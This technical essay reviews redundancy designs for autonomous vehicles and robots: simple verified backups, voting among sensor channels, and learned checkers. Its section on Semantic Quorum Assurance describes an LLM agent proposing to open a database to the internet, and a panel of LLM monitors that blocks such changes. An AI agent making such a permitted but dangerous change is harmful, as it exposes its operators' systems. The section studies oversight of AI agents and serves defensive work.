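Another way to reduce interventions is to keep several backups with different strengths. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Their two backups were the same conventional path-following program with different settings. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered faster. They calculated each backup's recoverable states in advance for every range of path curvature, which took about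 100 minutes per setting on a laptop. While driving, the robot only had to look up the recoverable states for the curves immediately ahead. It accepted a command from the advanced controller if at least one backup could recover from the resulting state.

The simulations covered 1,000 runs with each backup alone and 1,000 with both. In every run, the advanced controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. No run exceeded the 1-metre limit. With both backups, the advanced controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path, compared with 0.41 metres for the slower backup alone.

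Those simulations used the same equations of motion as the safety calculation. When Jäger and colleagues added wheel slip and sensor noise in a more realistic simulator, predicting one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was no longer enough, and the robot strayed more than 3 metres. On the physical robot, the worst deviation with a one-cycle prediction was 11.4 metres. With a ten-cycle prediction, either backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but with the two combined it exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, with a worst deviation of 1.11 metres. Only the 15-cycle prediction kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

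The researchers then had the system supervise a neural network that had learned to drive the robot from human examples. In three runs on an urban test track, with a 12-cycle prediction, the safe controllers stepped in about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. The design worked on a real robot with a learned controller, but the proof applied only to the equations, so the researchers had to find by trial a prediction length that worked on the robot.

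### What a possibly perfect channel is worth

A simple backup also changes the reliability calculation. Littlewood and Rushby's main example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs shutting down). The secondary channel is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that it may have no design faults.

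Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand, and a perfect B never fails. A system failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make a pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

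P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B = p_A × p_B.

The last step is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and does not change from one demand to the next. Knowing that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. If p_A and p_B are both 1 in 1,000, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in a million.

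Two complex channels do not allow this step. Each certainly contains faults, so the only useful figure for B is its probability of failing on a given demand, and that depends on the demand. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, as before. But both fail together on a hundredth of the hard demands, which is 1 demand in 10,000, a hundred times the product. When A fails, the demand was a hard one, and that makes a failure of B more likely. In general, the probability that both fail is

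p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_B is now B's own failure probability, θ measures how likely a channel is to fail on each demand, and the covariance shows how far the two find the same demands hard. Assessors would have to know that covariance, and testing each channel separately does not reveal it. A possibly perfect channel removes the problem, because if it is perfect it handles the hard demands as well as the easy ones.

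People must still estimate both numbers in the product, and their estimates may be linked. Assessors who see A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some shared error defeats the whole system, which makes the bound approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the figures above, the total becomes 1.1 in 100,000, of which C makes up 91 per cent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to linked estimates in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where they replace perfection with the weaker condition that the simple channel is "quasi-perfect".

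In a car, the learned driver would be A, and the monitor with its braking controller would be B. The bound holds even if the learned driver fails on every demand of some type, because p_A is then 1 and the bound is p_B. But B must be able to make the car safe on its own, and it must be designed to handle that type of demand. It also must not inherit A's mistakes. If B relies on A's list of objects, an object missing from the list makes both fail, and C is no longer small.

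A channel that can stop the machine on its own can also stop it unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby note that having two such channels makes missed shutdowns less likely but may make unneeded ones more likely. An unneeded shutdown is an expensive nuisance for a reactor, but it can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

### The backup also has to see

The main objection to a simple backup is that some systems need complex perception. A pendulum's controller reads the pole's angle directly from a sensor, but a car has to infer from camera images, radar or laser measurements that there is a stationary lorry 43 metres ahead. The learned channel is there to make that inference. A backup that relies on the learned channel's answer will miss whatever that channel misses, and a backup with equally capable perception of its own is no longer simple.

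Conventional designs have also failed to interpret sensor data correctly. Littlewood and Rushby mention the 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow. That software had no diverse backup, although other parts of the flight controls did.

Supporters of Simplex reply that the backup doesn't need to see everything. To avoid a collision, it does not matter whether the thing ahead is a lorry, a fallen tree or a sofa. The backup only has to detect that something solid is there, and that duty is narrow enough to verify. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the researchers behind Synergistic Simplex, uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional algorithm groups neighbouring lidar points into objects. Bansal and colleagues explain that detection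 is guaranteed for an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings of the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be.

This formula and the braking formula together give a maximum safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. An obstacle 0.7 metres high is certain to be detected at 60 metres, and with the same brakes as before, a car can stop in that distance from 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. If the guarantee must also cover obstacles 0.4 metres high, which are certain to be detected only at 30 metres, the designer has to limit the car to 16.2 m/s, or 58 km/h.

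The guarantee is also limited to stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away from the car, which add to the available distance as they move. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem, and they assume that the sensors and brakes work. Because the algorithm ignores lanes, Perception Simplex may stop for an object that the car would have passed safely.

### Letting the backup use learned outputs

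Synergistic Simplex tries to remove these needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe plan, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the plan violates, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. The car follows a plan only if it passes the check and otherwise brakes safely, so the guarantee still holds.

Information also flows from the learned layer to the safety layer, which certification standards normally forbid. The safety layer uses the learned layer's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how strongly to react. It brakes for an object in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores objects beyond the adjacent lanes.

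Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use a learned output if it neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. If it fed into the detector, a single fault could make both the detector and the safety layer miss the same obstacle. They accept lane detection on this basis, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, just as a car with faulty brakes is.

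Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle alone does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. When both fail, the probability of an unsafe action is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but its size depends on f₃. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.56, compared with 0.92 with no safety layer.

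Such double failures may not be rare. Under the rule, lane detection counts as independent if neither function feeds the other, but both can still use the same camera images and the same early layers of a network. Low sun or an unfamiliar road surface could make both fail at once. The guarantee excludes these joint failures by definition, so it gives no information about how often they happen.

The researchers tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator with a learned driving model called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. In each of two scenarios, they ran the learned model alone, Perception Simplex, and Synergistic Simplex ten times each, always in clear weather without traffic.

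| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a nearby lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision with the obstacle in the car's lane, but the car stopped there and never finished the route. When the obstacle was in a nearby lane, where there was no collision to prevent, Perception Simplex still stopped the car in nine runs out of ten. The lane estimates eliminated most of those stops, but the completed runs took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

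TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning with a different planner in a different simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. No single system has yet used both kinds of communication. The experiments demonstrate the mechanism under faults the researchers chose, but they do not estimate how often a real network would miss an obstacle, or how often its lane estimate would be wrong at the same time.

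### Conventional paths beside learned ones

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that backs up several neural networks with a complete non-learned perception path. This path groups lidar points and fits simple shapes of fixed size to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If a scene is unlike the networks' training data, the car is supposed to switch to this path and either continue with restrictions or stop.

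The decision to switch depends on an anomaly monitor, which is itself a neural network that learns what normal camera images look like. This differs greatly from Simplex, where engineers verify the decision rule too. If the monitor wrongly accepts a scene as normal, the system doesn't switch, however reliable the fallback path is.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network found no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay in the road, and the car stopped after the anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This doesn't show that the network would recognise other people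 lying in other roads. The researchers did not test the automatic switch to the non-learned path. The test with the person suggests a weakness in that path, since a cylinder meant for someone standing may be a poor fit for someone lying down.

Nvidia describes the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a dual stack, in which an end-to-end learned model drives the car and a conventional safety stack runs in parallel. A conventional driving stack is usually a very large program and often contains neural networks for detecting objects. It may be easier to inspect than an end-to-end model, but it isn't simple enough to be possibly perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. The product bound therefore doesn't apply, and the value of the second channel depends on how often both channels fail on the same scenes.

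### Where a simple backup exists

A task has a simple backup if engineers can write the danger as a limit on quantities that the machine measures reliably, and if some simple action always keeps the machine within that limit. The table sorts the tasks discussed so far by these two conditions.

| Task | Simple backup | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Conventional controller with a known region of attraction | An accurate model of the motor and pole |
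| Keeping a robot near its path | Conventional path follower | A long enough prediction to cover wheel slip and delays |
| Shutting down a reactor | Hard-wired trip | Correct safety requirements |
| Keeping an aircraft clear of terrain | Roll upright and pull up | An accurate map and position |
| Not hitting a stationary object | Lidar detection and braking | The object's height and the car's speed |
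| Crossing or merging with traffic | None known with a comparable guarantee | A limit on what other road users may do |
| Recognising a flooded road, a closed lane or an officer's signals | None known | A measurable definition of the danger |

Zheng and colleagues propose a way to move tasks up this table. Learned perception would produce an explicit list of objects with their positions and relationships, and engineers would write safety rules about that list. A rule such as "do not enter a lane that is closed" then becomes easy to check, but the "closed" label still comes from a neural network. They acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the list and say that engineers should not treat it as unquestionably true.

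The Waymo recalls fall mostly in the last row. A lidar backup like the one in Perception Simplex would have helped little at the flooded road, because standing water has almost no height, so it lies outside the detection guarantee. In the closed freeway lanes, the backup might have stopped a car before it hit a parked digger, but it would not have kept the car out of the lane, since the space between the cones was empty. It also would not have made a car wait for a school bus in the next lane with its stop arm out.

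Stopping is also not always safe. A car that halts in a live freeway lane avoids the object ahead but can be hit by the traffic behind. The operator can avoid this danger by not running the machine in such places, as Waymo did when it stopped driverless freeway trips, but passengers then lose the service the learned channel was meant to provide.

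## The case for several unlike channels

Engineers know of no backup that can handle closed lanes, floodwater and an officer's hand signals and is simple enough to verify. Some therefore accept that every channel will be complex and sometimes wrong, and rely on differences between the channels. Low sun may blind a camera, for example, while a radar still measures the distance to the lorry ahead. No single channel then has to serve as the reference, provided that two channels rarely go wrong in the same scene.

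With several unlike channels, each one can be far less reliable than the whole system has to be, as in a two-out-of-three vote. A spare channel can also drive, so it may be able to take a car to the hard shoulder instead of stopping it in a live lane.

### A rule for choices with no majority

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, has argued this way for years. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) applied a majority rule to separate sensor subsystems. The rule covered both real objects that a subsystem misses and "ghosts", which it reports although nothing is there. Three answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, always contain a majority, but answers to other questions may not. In Mobileye's example, one system proposes turning left, another turning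 right and a third going straight on. Three systems that each estimate the shape of the car's lane will also give three different answers.

*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, extends the majority rule to such choices with a scheme called Primary, Guardian, Fallback. The Primary proposes an answer, such as a lane shape or a path, and the Guardian only judges whether that answer is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car instead uses the answer of the Fallback, a separate system that does the same job as the Primary.

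For a yes-or-no question, an arrangement of Primary, Guardian and Fallback gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the lidar the Fallback, and the question is whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, they already form a majority. If they disagree, the lidar decides, and its answer always matches one of theirs, which gives that answer a majority.

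Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state, without proof, a theorem that the combination fails with probability on the order of ε² if each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent. Checking each case confirms this, where a Guardian fails if it accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one.

| Primary | Guardian | Answer the car uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, so it accepts | Primary's | Right, whatever the Fallback proposes |
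| Right | Wrong, so it rejects | Fallback's | Wrong only if the Fallback is wrong |
| Wrong | Right, so it rejects | Fallback's | Wrong only if the Fallback is wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong, so it accepts | Primary's | Wrong, whatever the Fallback proposes |

The result is therefore wrong exactly when at least two of the three systems fail, as in a majority vote. If each system fails with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, the two-out-of-three formula gives a probability of about 3 in a million that the result is wrong. The Primary and the Fallback can propose quite different paths without causing an alarm, because nothing compares them.

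Shared failures weaken the rule as much as they weaken a vote. Suppose each system still fails in 1 scene out of 1,000, but when one fails, each of the others has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too. Each pair then fails together in 1 scene out of 10,000. The combination fails in 3 scenes out of 10,000 if the three pairs always fail in different scenes, and in 1 out of 10,000 if all three systems fail whenever any two do. It is then between 33 and 100 times worse than with independent systems, and only about 3 to 10 times better than a single system.

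A single failure probability for the Guardian also hides the difference between its two errors. Let p be the failure probability of the Primary and of the Fallback, m the probability that the Guardian accepts a bad answer, and a the probability that it rejects a good one. If all these failures are independent, the combination fails with probability

pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)ap,

or roughly p(m + a + p). Take p = 0.001 and a Guardian that misses one bad answer in ten and rejects one good answer in a hundred. The result is about 1 in 9,000, only nine times better than the Primary alone. To reach 3 in a million, the Guardian has to be about as accurate as the systems that drive.

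The Guardian also needs a definition of "valid" that includes every safe plan, not only the one it would have chosen. For distances to other vehicles, Mobileye uses a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which separate correct from incorrect driving. But the formulas need a description of the scene, so the Guardian has to perceive the road for itself, and no formula can determine which markings form the car's lane.

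### Why train the channels separately

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that a single large network that learns to combine data from three kinds of sensor may never make full use of its best evidence. They construct an artificial example to demonstrate this.

The correct answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three sensors report y, and each errs independently with a small probability ε. The "radar" and "lidar" each supply a number that equals y unless the sensor errs. The "camera" supplies three numbers that each look random, and only their product equals y, unless the sensor errs. The camera holds as much information about y as either of the others but is much harder to learn from.

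Small networks that each learn one sensor, followed by a majority vote, reach an error rate on the order of ε². A single network trained on all the inputs at once stays at an error rate of about ε for a time T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera alone. With ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 times T. This is probably because radar and lidar contradict each other in only about 2 of every 1,000 examples, and only those examples do much to train the network on the camera.

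The example shows that joint training can waste a sensor, but not how often this happens in real cars, where sensor errors are not independent by construction. Mobileye also sells the modular approach that the example favours. Its system does include an end-to-end output, which goes straight from images to control commands. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider this output acceptable as one redundant component with a fairly high failure rate.

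### BMW's sensor channels

BMW has deployed a related design in its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away. At Level 3 (L3) on the car industry's automation scale, the car drives itself in limited conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the system's safety design through a simplified example.

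A car is following a vehicle that steers around another vehicle stopped partly in the lane. The car's radar, camera and lidar each feed a separate channel, which tracks the objects ahead and calculates the distance the car must keep at its present speed, with margins for errors and delays. If an object in the lane is closer than that, the channel requests emergency braking, and the car brakes when at least two of the three channels request it. The car can therefore still brake if one channel misses the stopped vehicle, and it does not brake if only one channel detects an object that isn't there.

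Each channel reports only whether the car is too close, so the voter never has to compare paths. The channels may still cross the threshold at different moments, as the correct programs in the radar example did, but here they soon agree. If two channels' estimates of the distance to a stationary vehicle differ by 1 metre, a car approaching it at 60 km/h receives their requests 0.06 seconds apart.

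As in the design of Ghadhab and colleagues, a separate comfort channel with no safety duties does the everyday driving, and these safety channels act only if it fails to respond sufficiently.

In the product itself, the comfort channel plans with the combined data from all the sensors and takes safety limits into account. Each sensor channel also computes its own safety limit. If the car violates two or more of these limits, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Werling and colleagues note the strong resemblance to Mobileye's rule and to doer/checker/fallback designs. The comfort channel is the doer, the sensor channels together form the checker, and the fallback is a path instead of a full emergency stop.

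Werling and colleagues call the three channels "mostly" independent. All three need to know which lane an object is in, and the example ignores errors in that estimate. Heavy rain could also impair several sensors at once. The design monitors for extreme weather and responds by asking the driver to take over or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, so it does not rely on voting among the channels in those conditions. Restricting the system to low-speed motorway jams removes many other scenes that might defeat all three channels.

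Unlike channels in a car can share brakes and steering. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a study with BMW that does not concern the Personal Pilot specifically, describes two channels that can each drive the car. The fallback channel has its own sensors, driving computer and vehicle control. It can also operate the main channel's brakes and steering, which have more functions than its own, so the car can still use them if the main computer fails.

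### Voting among trained networks

Sensor diversity does not help where only one kind of sensor can do the job, such as reading the text on a road sign. N-version machine learning applies the idea of N-version software to trained networks. It gives the same input to different models and combines their answers.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on German traffic signs. The networks have different internal structures but learned from the same training set. The researchers used half of the 12,630 test images to set each network's voting weight and the other half to compare the voting methods. They counted errors that could lead to a bad accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, as serious.

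Majority voting gives each network one vote and uses AlexNet's answer if all three differ. Soft voting adds up the percentages that the networks assign to each sign and picks the sign with the highest total. Weighted soft voting first multiplies each network's percentages by a weight that is higher for networks with fewer dangerous errors. Here the weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

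| Network or voting method | Correct answers | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote did worse than the best network alone, because two weaker networks can outvote a stronger one. Using AlexNet, the weakest network, as the tie-breaker also made its results worse. Weighted soft voting did better than each network on its own and cut serious errors from 17 to 11, since the weaker networks then matter mainly when the strongest assigns similar percentages to several signs.

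However, the gain in overall accuracy is small, about 17 images out of 6,315. If the networks had erred independently, a majority vote would have been wrong on about 0.3 per cent of images instead of 2.1. The weights are also awkward to choose. Gao and colleagues tried a plain weighted vote, in which each network casts its whole weight for one sign. With a weight of 0.573, EfficientNetB0 wins every vote, so the result should equal its own accuracy of 98.13 per cent. The reported figure is 97.13, which looks like a misprint.

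Averaging can also work for control commands when the safe commands are close together. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that combined the steering angles of three networks, giving more weight to those with smaller past errors. Averaging suits lane keeping, but not choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

Designers can also combine the approaches. The Clausthal system described earlier first switches among several learned perception paths, a principle Aslam and colleagues call "safety in numbers", and uses its non-learned path only for scenes where all the learned paths fail.

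### Four designs for a highway pilot

Redundant designs differ most in what they do after a failure or a disagreement between channels. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four such designs, taken from an industry working group, for a Level 4 highway pilot, which drives on motorways with no human supervision. The researchers work at the University of Florence and at TTTech Auto, a Viennese automotive technology supplier.

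In majority voting, three channels with different software each do the whole driving task. Two identical simple voters take an inexact vote on the channels' outputs. When two channels stop producing output, the voters use the output of the remaining one.

The channel-wise doer/checker/fallback design has a main driving system, a fallback that constantly plans minimal risk manoeuvres, and one monitor that checks the plans of both against its own picture of the surroundings. Two simple selectors choose which plan reaches the actuators. The monitor also checks that the selectors received the commands the driving systems sent. The car stops after any single failure.

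The layer-wise design has one checker for the main system and another for the fallback. If the fallback or its checker fails, the main system keeps driving. If the main system or its checker fails, the fallback stops the car.

AD-EYE, which grew out of academic research, has a main channel and a supervisor with simplified perception. The supervisor sets limits for the main channel. If the main channel violates them, a fallback takes over, but nothing checks the fallback's plan.

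The two doer/checker/fallback designs check the fallback, which gives them an advantage over Mobileye's basic rule. If the main system and the fallback both propose dangerous plans, a working checker can reject both, and the car still has an emergency stop stored in advance. All four designs use this stored stop when they cannot select a plan. The stop may fail because it follows a fixed braking path without perceiving the road.

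Drago and colleagues modelled each design as a system that moves at random from working to safe (stopped under control) or unsafe. They assumed that complex parts, such as driving channels and checkers, fail at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, and simple parts, such as voters and selectors, at 1 in a million per hour. They gave each remaining assumption a baseline value and a range.

| Assumption | Baseline | Values tried |
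|---|---|---|
| Share of complex-part failures that strike several parts at once | 12.5% | 5% to 20% (15% in one passage) |
| Share of complex-part failures that are erratic instead of silent | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Success rate of the stored emergency stop | 85% | 75% to 95% |
| Rate at which healthy voting channels fail to agree, per hour | None | 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million |

Over the first 35,000 hours of operation, the layer-wise design was the safest. The channel-wise design came second, overtaking majority voting with rare disagreement as time went on. AD-EYE and majority voting with medium disagreement came next. Majority voting with frequent disagreement was the least safe and had the shortest expected time in service. With rare or medium disagreement, majority voting had the longest.

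At the highest assumed rate, healthy channels fail to agree once in 10,000 hours. Each time, the car attempts the stored stop, which fails 15 times in 100, so disagreement alone makes the car unsafe 15 times per million hours. A single channel with the same stored stop for silent failures would become unsafe about 4 times per million hours. Voting with disagreement this frequent is therefore nearly four times as dangerous as using one channel, even if none of the voting channels ever fails.

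The order changes over unlimited time. AD-EYE is the most likely to end in a safe stop, followed by the channel-wise design. Majority voting does better when the channels disagree often than when they disagree less often, because the car stops before failures can accumulate. A car that keeps driving after one channel fails is more available, but it has less protection when the next one fails.

Other results were less intuitive. Raising the share of independent failures shortened the expected time in service of every design. The model keeps the total failure rate constant, so a higher share makes independent failures more frequent and the rarer shared ones less frequent. The share hardly affected how often the designs ended unsafely. More erratic failures lengthened the running time of AD-EYE and the channel-wise design without making them safer. The increase arose partly because an erratic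 fallback in AD-EYE can go unnoticed.

Drago and colleagues acknowledge that they tested nothing against real vehicles and that their ranking is more trustworthy than their numbers. They assume constant failure rates and no repairs. The constant rate is the weaker assumption for learned channels, because their failures cluster in particular scenes. Drago and colleagues also assume that the simple voters and selectors fail only silently and independently. An inexact voter, which has to decide whether two complete paths are "close enough", may not be that simple.

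The comparison also treats the designs unequally. In the model, healthy voting channels sometimes disagree, but a checker raises false alarms only after it has failed. A real learned checker would also raise some while working as designed, and each would cause a change of control or a stop. The advantage of doer/checker/fallback designs over voting therefore depends on the study's assumption that healthy checkers raise no false alarms. However, learned planners may disagree more than once in 10,000 hours when a road offers several safe paths, which would make voting on paths look even worse.

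### Quorums for discrete actions

Approving or rejecting an action avoids the problem of comparing paths. Some researchers therefore apply the same idea to AI agents that change the settings of cloud computing systems. These agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks by themselves.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to fix a failed database connection and proposes opening the database to the whole internet. The command is valid and the agent has permission, so ordinary access controls let it through. In the paper's system, a panel of other language models examines each proposal and the evidence behind it. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read data but cannot change anything. Their votes carry different weights, some roles have a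 veto, and riskier changes need more support. A separate program carries out a change only after verifying the signed votes.

On 500 test scenarios, with the ambiguous ones left out of the safety results, a single checking model approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. He and Yu tested their own prototype on scenarios modelled on real operations, not on a live system. Majority voting alone would not explain the drop, because three independent models that each approve 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes would still approve 9 per cent by majority, and 0.6 per cent if all three had to agree. The panel's rules favour refusal, which usually does little harm here because a change to a server can wait, but refusing to act is never harmless in a moving car. The panel also added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk of the change, and a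 car at 20 m/s covers 29 to 82 metres in that time.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose quorums for self-driving cars as well as AI assistants. They borrow from methods for networks of computers in which a faulty member may send different answers to different colleagues. Three channels can outvote one faulty channel if they share a sound voter. Without a trusted voter, the channels have to reach agreement among themselves, and tolerating one such fault takes four. A decision then needs three matching votes. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, of which at least one is healthy, so the groups cannot settle on different decisions.

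Majority voting can overrule the only channel that detects a danger. If four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person, the car drives on, even if the fifth is right.

### False stops and cost

If a car brakes whenever any one channel detects an obstacle, no lone warning is overruled, but the car also brakes for every channel's false detections. Suppose each of three independent channels misses 1 real obstacle in 1,000 and reports a false one in 1 empty scene in 1,000. If one detection is enough, the car misses 1 obstacle in a billion but brakes unnecessarily in 3 empty scenes in 1,000. If all three channels must detect the obstacle, the car misses 3 obstacles in 1,000 and brakes unnecessarily in 1 empty scene in a billion. Requiring two detections gives about 3 in a million for both errors, which is why Werling and colleagues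 call it a suitable compromise.

Unlike channels also disagree in harmless ways, and a car that treats every difference as a fault stops too often. *The Safety Shell* (2023) raises this objection against designs that cross-check several kinds of perception. BMW addresses it by having the channels vote on a safety limit instead of comparing what they perceive. Mobileye uses a Fallback that keeps driving, so a false alarm by the Guardian switches control to the Fallback but need not stop the car. If the Primary has begun to pass an obstacle on the left, though, the Fallback has to plan from that position, even if it would have chosen a different one.

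Using several complex channels adds to the cost of every car and to the cost of development. Mobileye says the price of lidar-centred designs makes them harder to sell widely. Computing power is also a constraint. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz calculate that a standard transformer, the type of network behind most large AI models, would need about 100 trillion operations per second for part of the object detection in 32 camera images. Their company's chip delivers 34 trillion, which a design with several subsystems has to divide among them.

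Mobileye's remedy restricts which parts of the network exchange information. A standard transformer links each of the 9,600 image pieces to every other, making 92 million links. Mobileye adds 32 "link" elements per image, connects the pieces of an image only to these, and connects the link elements to one another. That leaves about 1.4 million links, nearly 70 times fewer. The company claims a speed-up of about 100 times with slightly better detection. These figures come from the chip's maker, but they suggest that computing load alone does not rule out several learned channels.

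The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets developers build redundant channels to a lower grade only if each channel meets the safety requirement by itself. Camera, radar and lidar channels all miss some objects, so none of them meets it alone. Werling and colleagues conclude that BMW had to develop every channel to the original grade. Redundancy still reduces testing, because testing each channel separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole car, provided that the channels fail independently.

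## The case for a learned system that checks another

Several channels that can each drive are expensive to build. A learned checker may provide some of the same protection for less, because it does not have to drive. It decides whether the car may follow the path that the main system proposes, much as Mobileye's Guardian does. A learned checker could in principle recognise a closed lane or a flooded road, which no verified monitor can do, but it lacks the proof that made the simple backup trustworthy.

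### Why judging may be easier than driving

A checker only has to judge whether a single path is acceptable, while a planner has to find a good one among thousands. The checker can accept both a pass on the left and a pass on the right, so having several right answers is not a problem. A small network may therefore be enough. *DriveVer* (2026) describes a lightweight learned evaluator that checks and corrects a separate planner's paths. In one example, the planner's path ran so close to a bus that the car hit it, and the evaluator moved the path sideways.

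*DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) splits the check of a proposed path into two parts. A network uses front-camera images to predict where the car may drive and which spaces other vehicles will occupy over the next four seconds. The easier part is left to a fixed rule, which simulates the car along the path and tests whether any of its corners or its centre leaves the drivable area or enters an occupied space.

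The researchers also replaced the rule with a network trained on 66,385 labelled paths to give the verdict. Given the same maps, the network and the rule differed by only 0.01 points on the benchmark's 100-point scale, well within statistical error. Replacing the predicted maps with the true ones helped slightly, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from perception. For collisions and road edges, engineers can write the verdict as a rule, so only the description of the scene has to be learned.

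The other reason to use a learned checker is that some checks require understanding the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes may be clear, so a check for obstacles would accept a path past the fire, although the car should turn round or take another route. Nobody has written a reliable rule for recognising such scenes in camera images, so a checker that rejects the path must have learned to recognise a fire and the danger it poses.

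### What Waymo states and what it has shown

Waymo once used many specialised networks, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company has moved to fewer, larger models because many small modules become impossible to maintain. It also warns that a network which turns images directly into steering commands is hard to understand. Waymo therefore adds a "separate, AI-based safety system" that tests every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

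Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its operating scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour Waymo because of its long head start.

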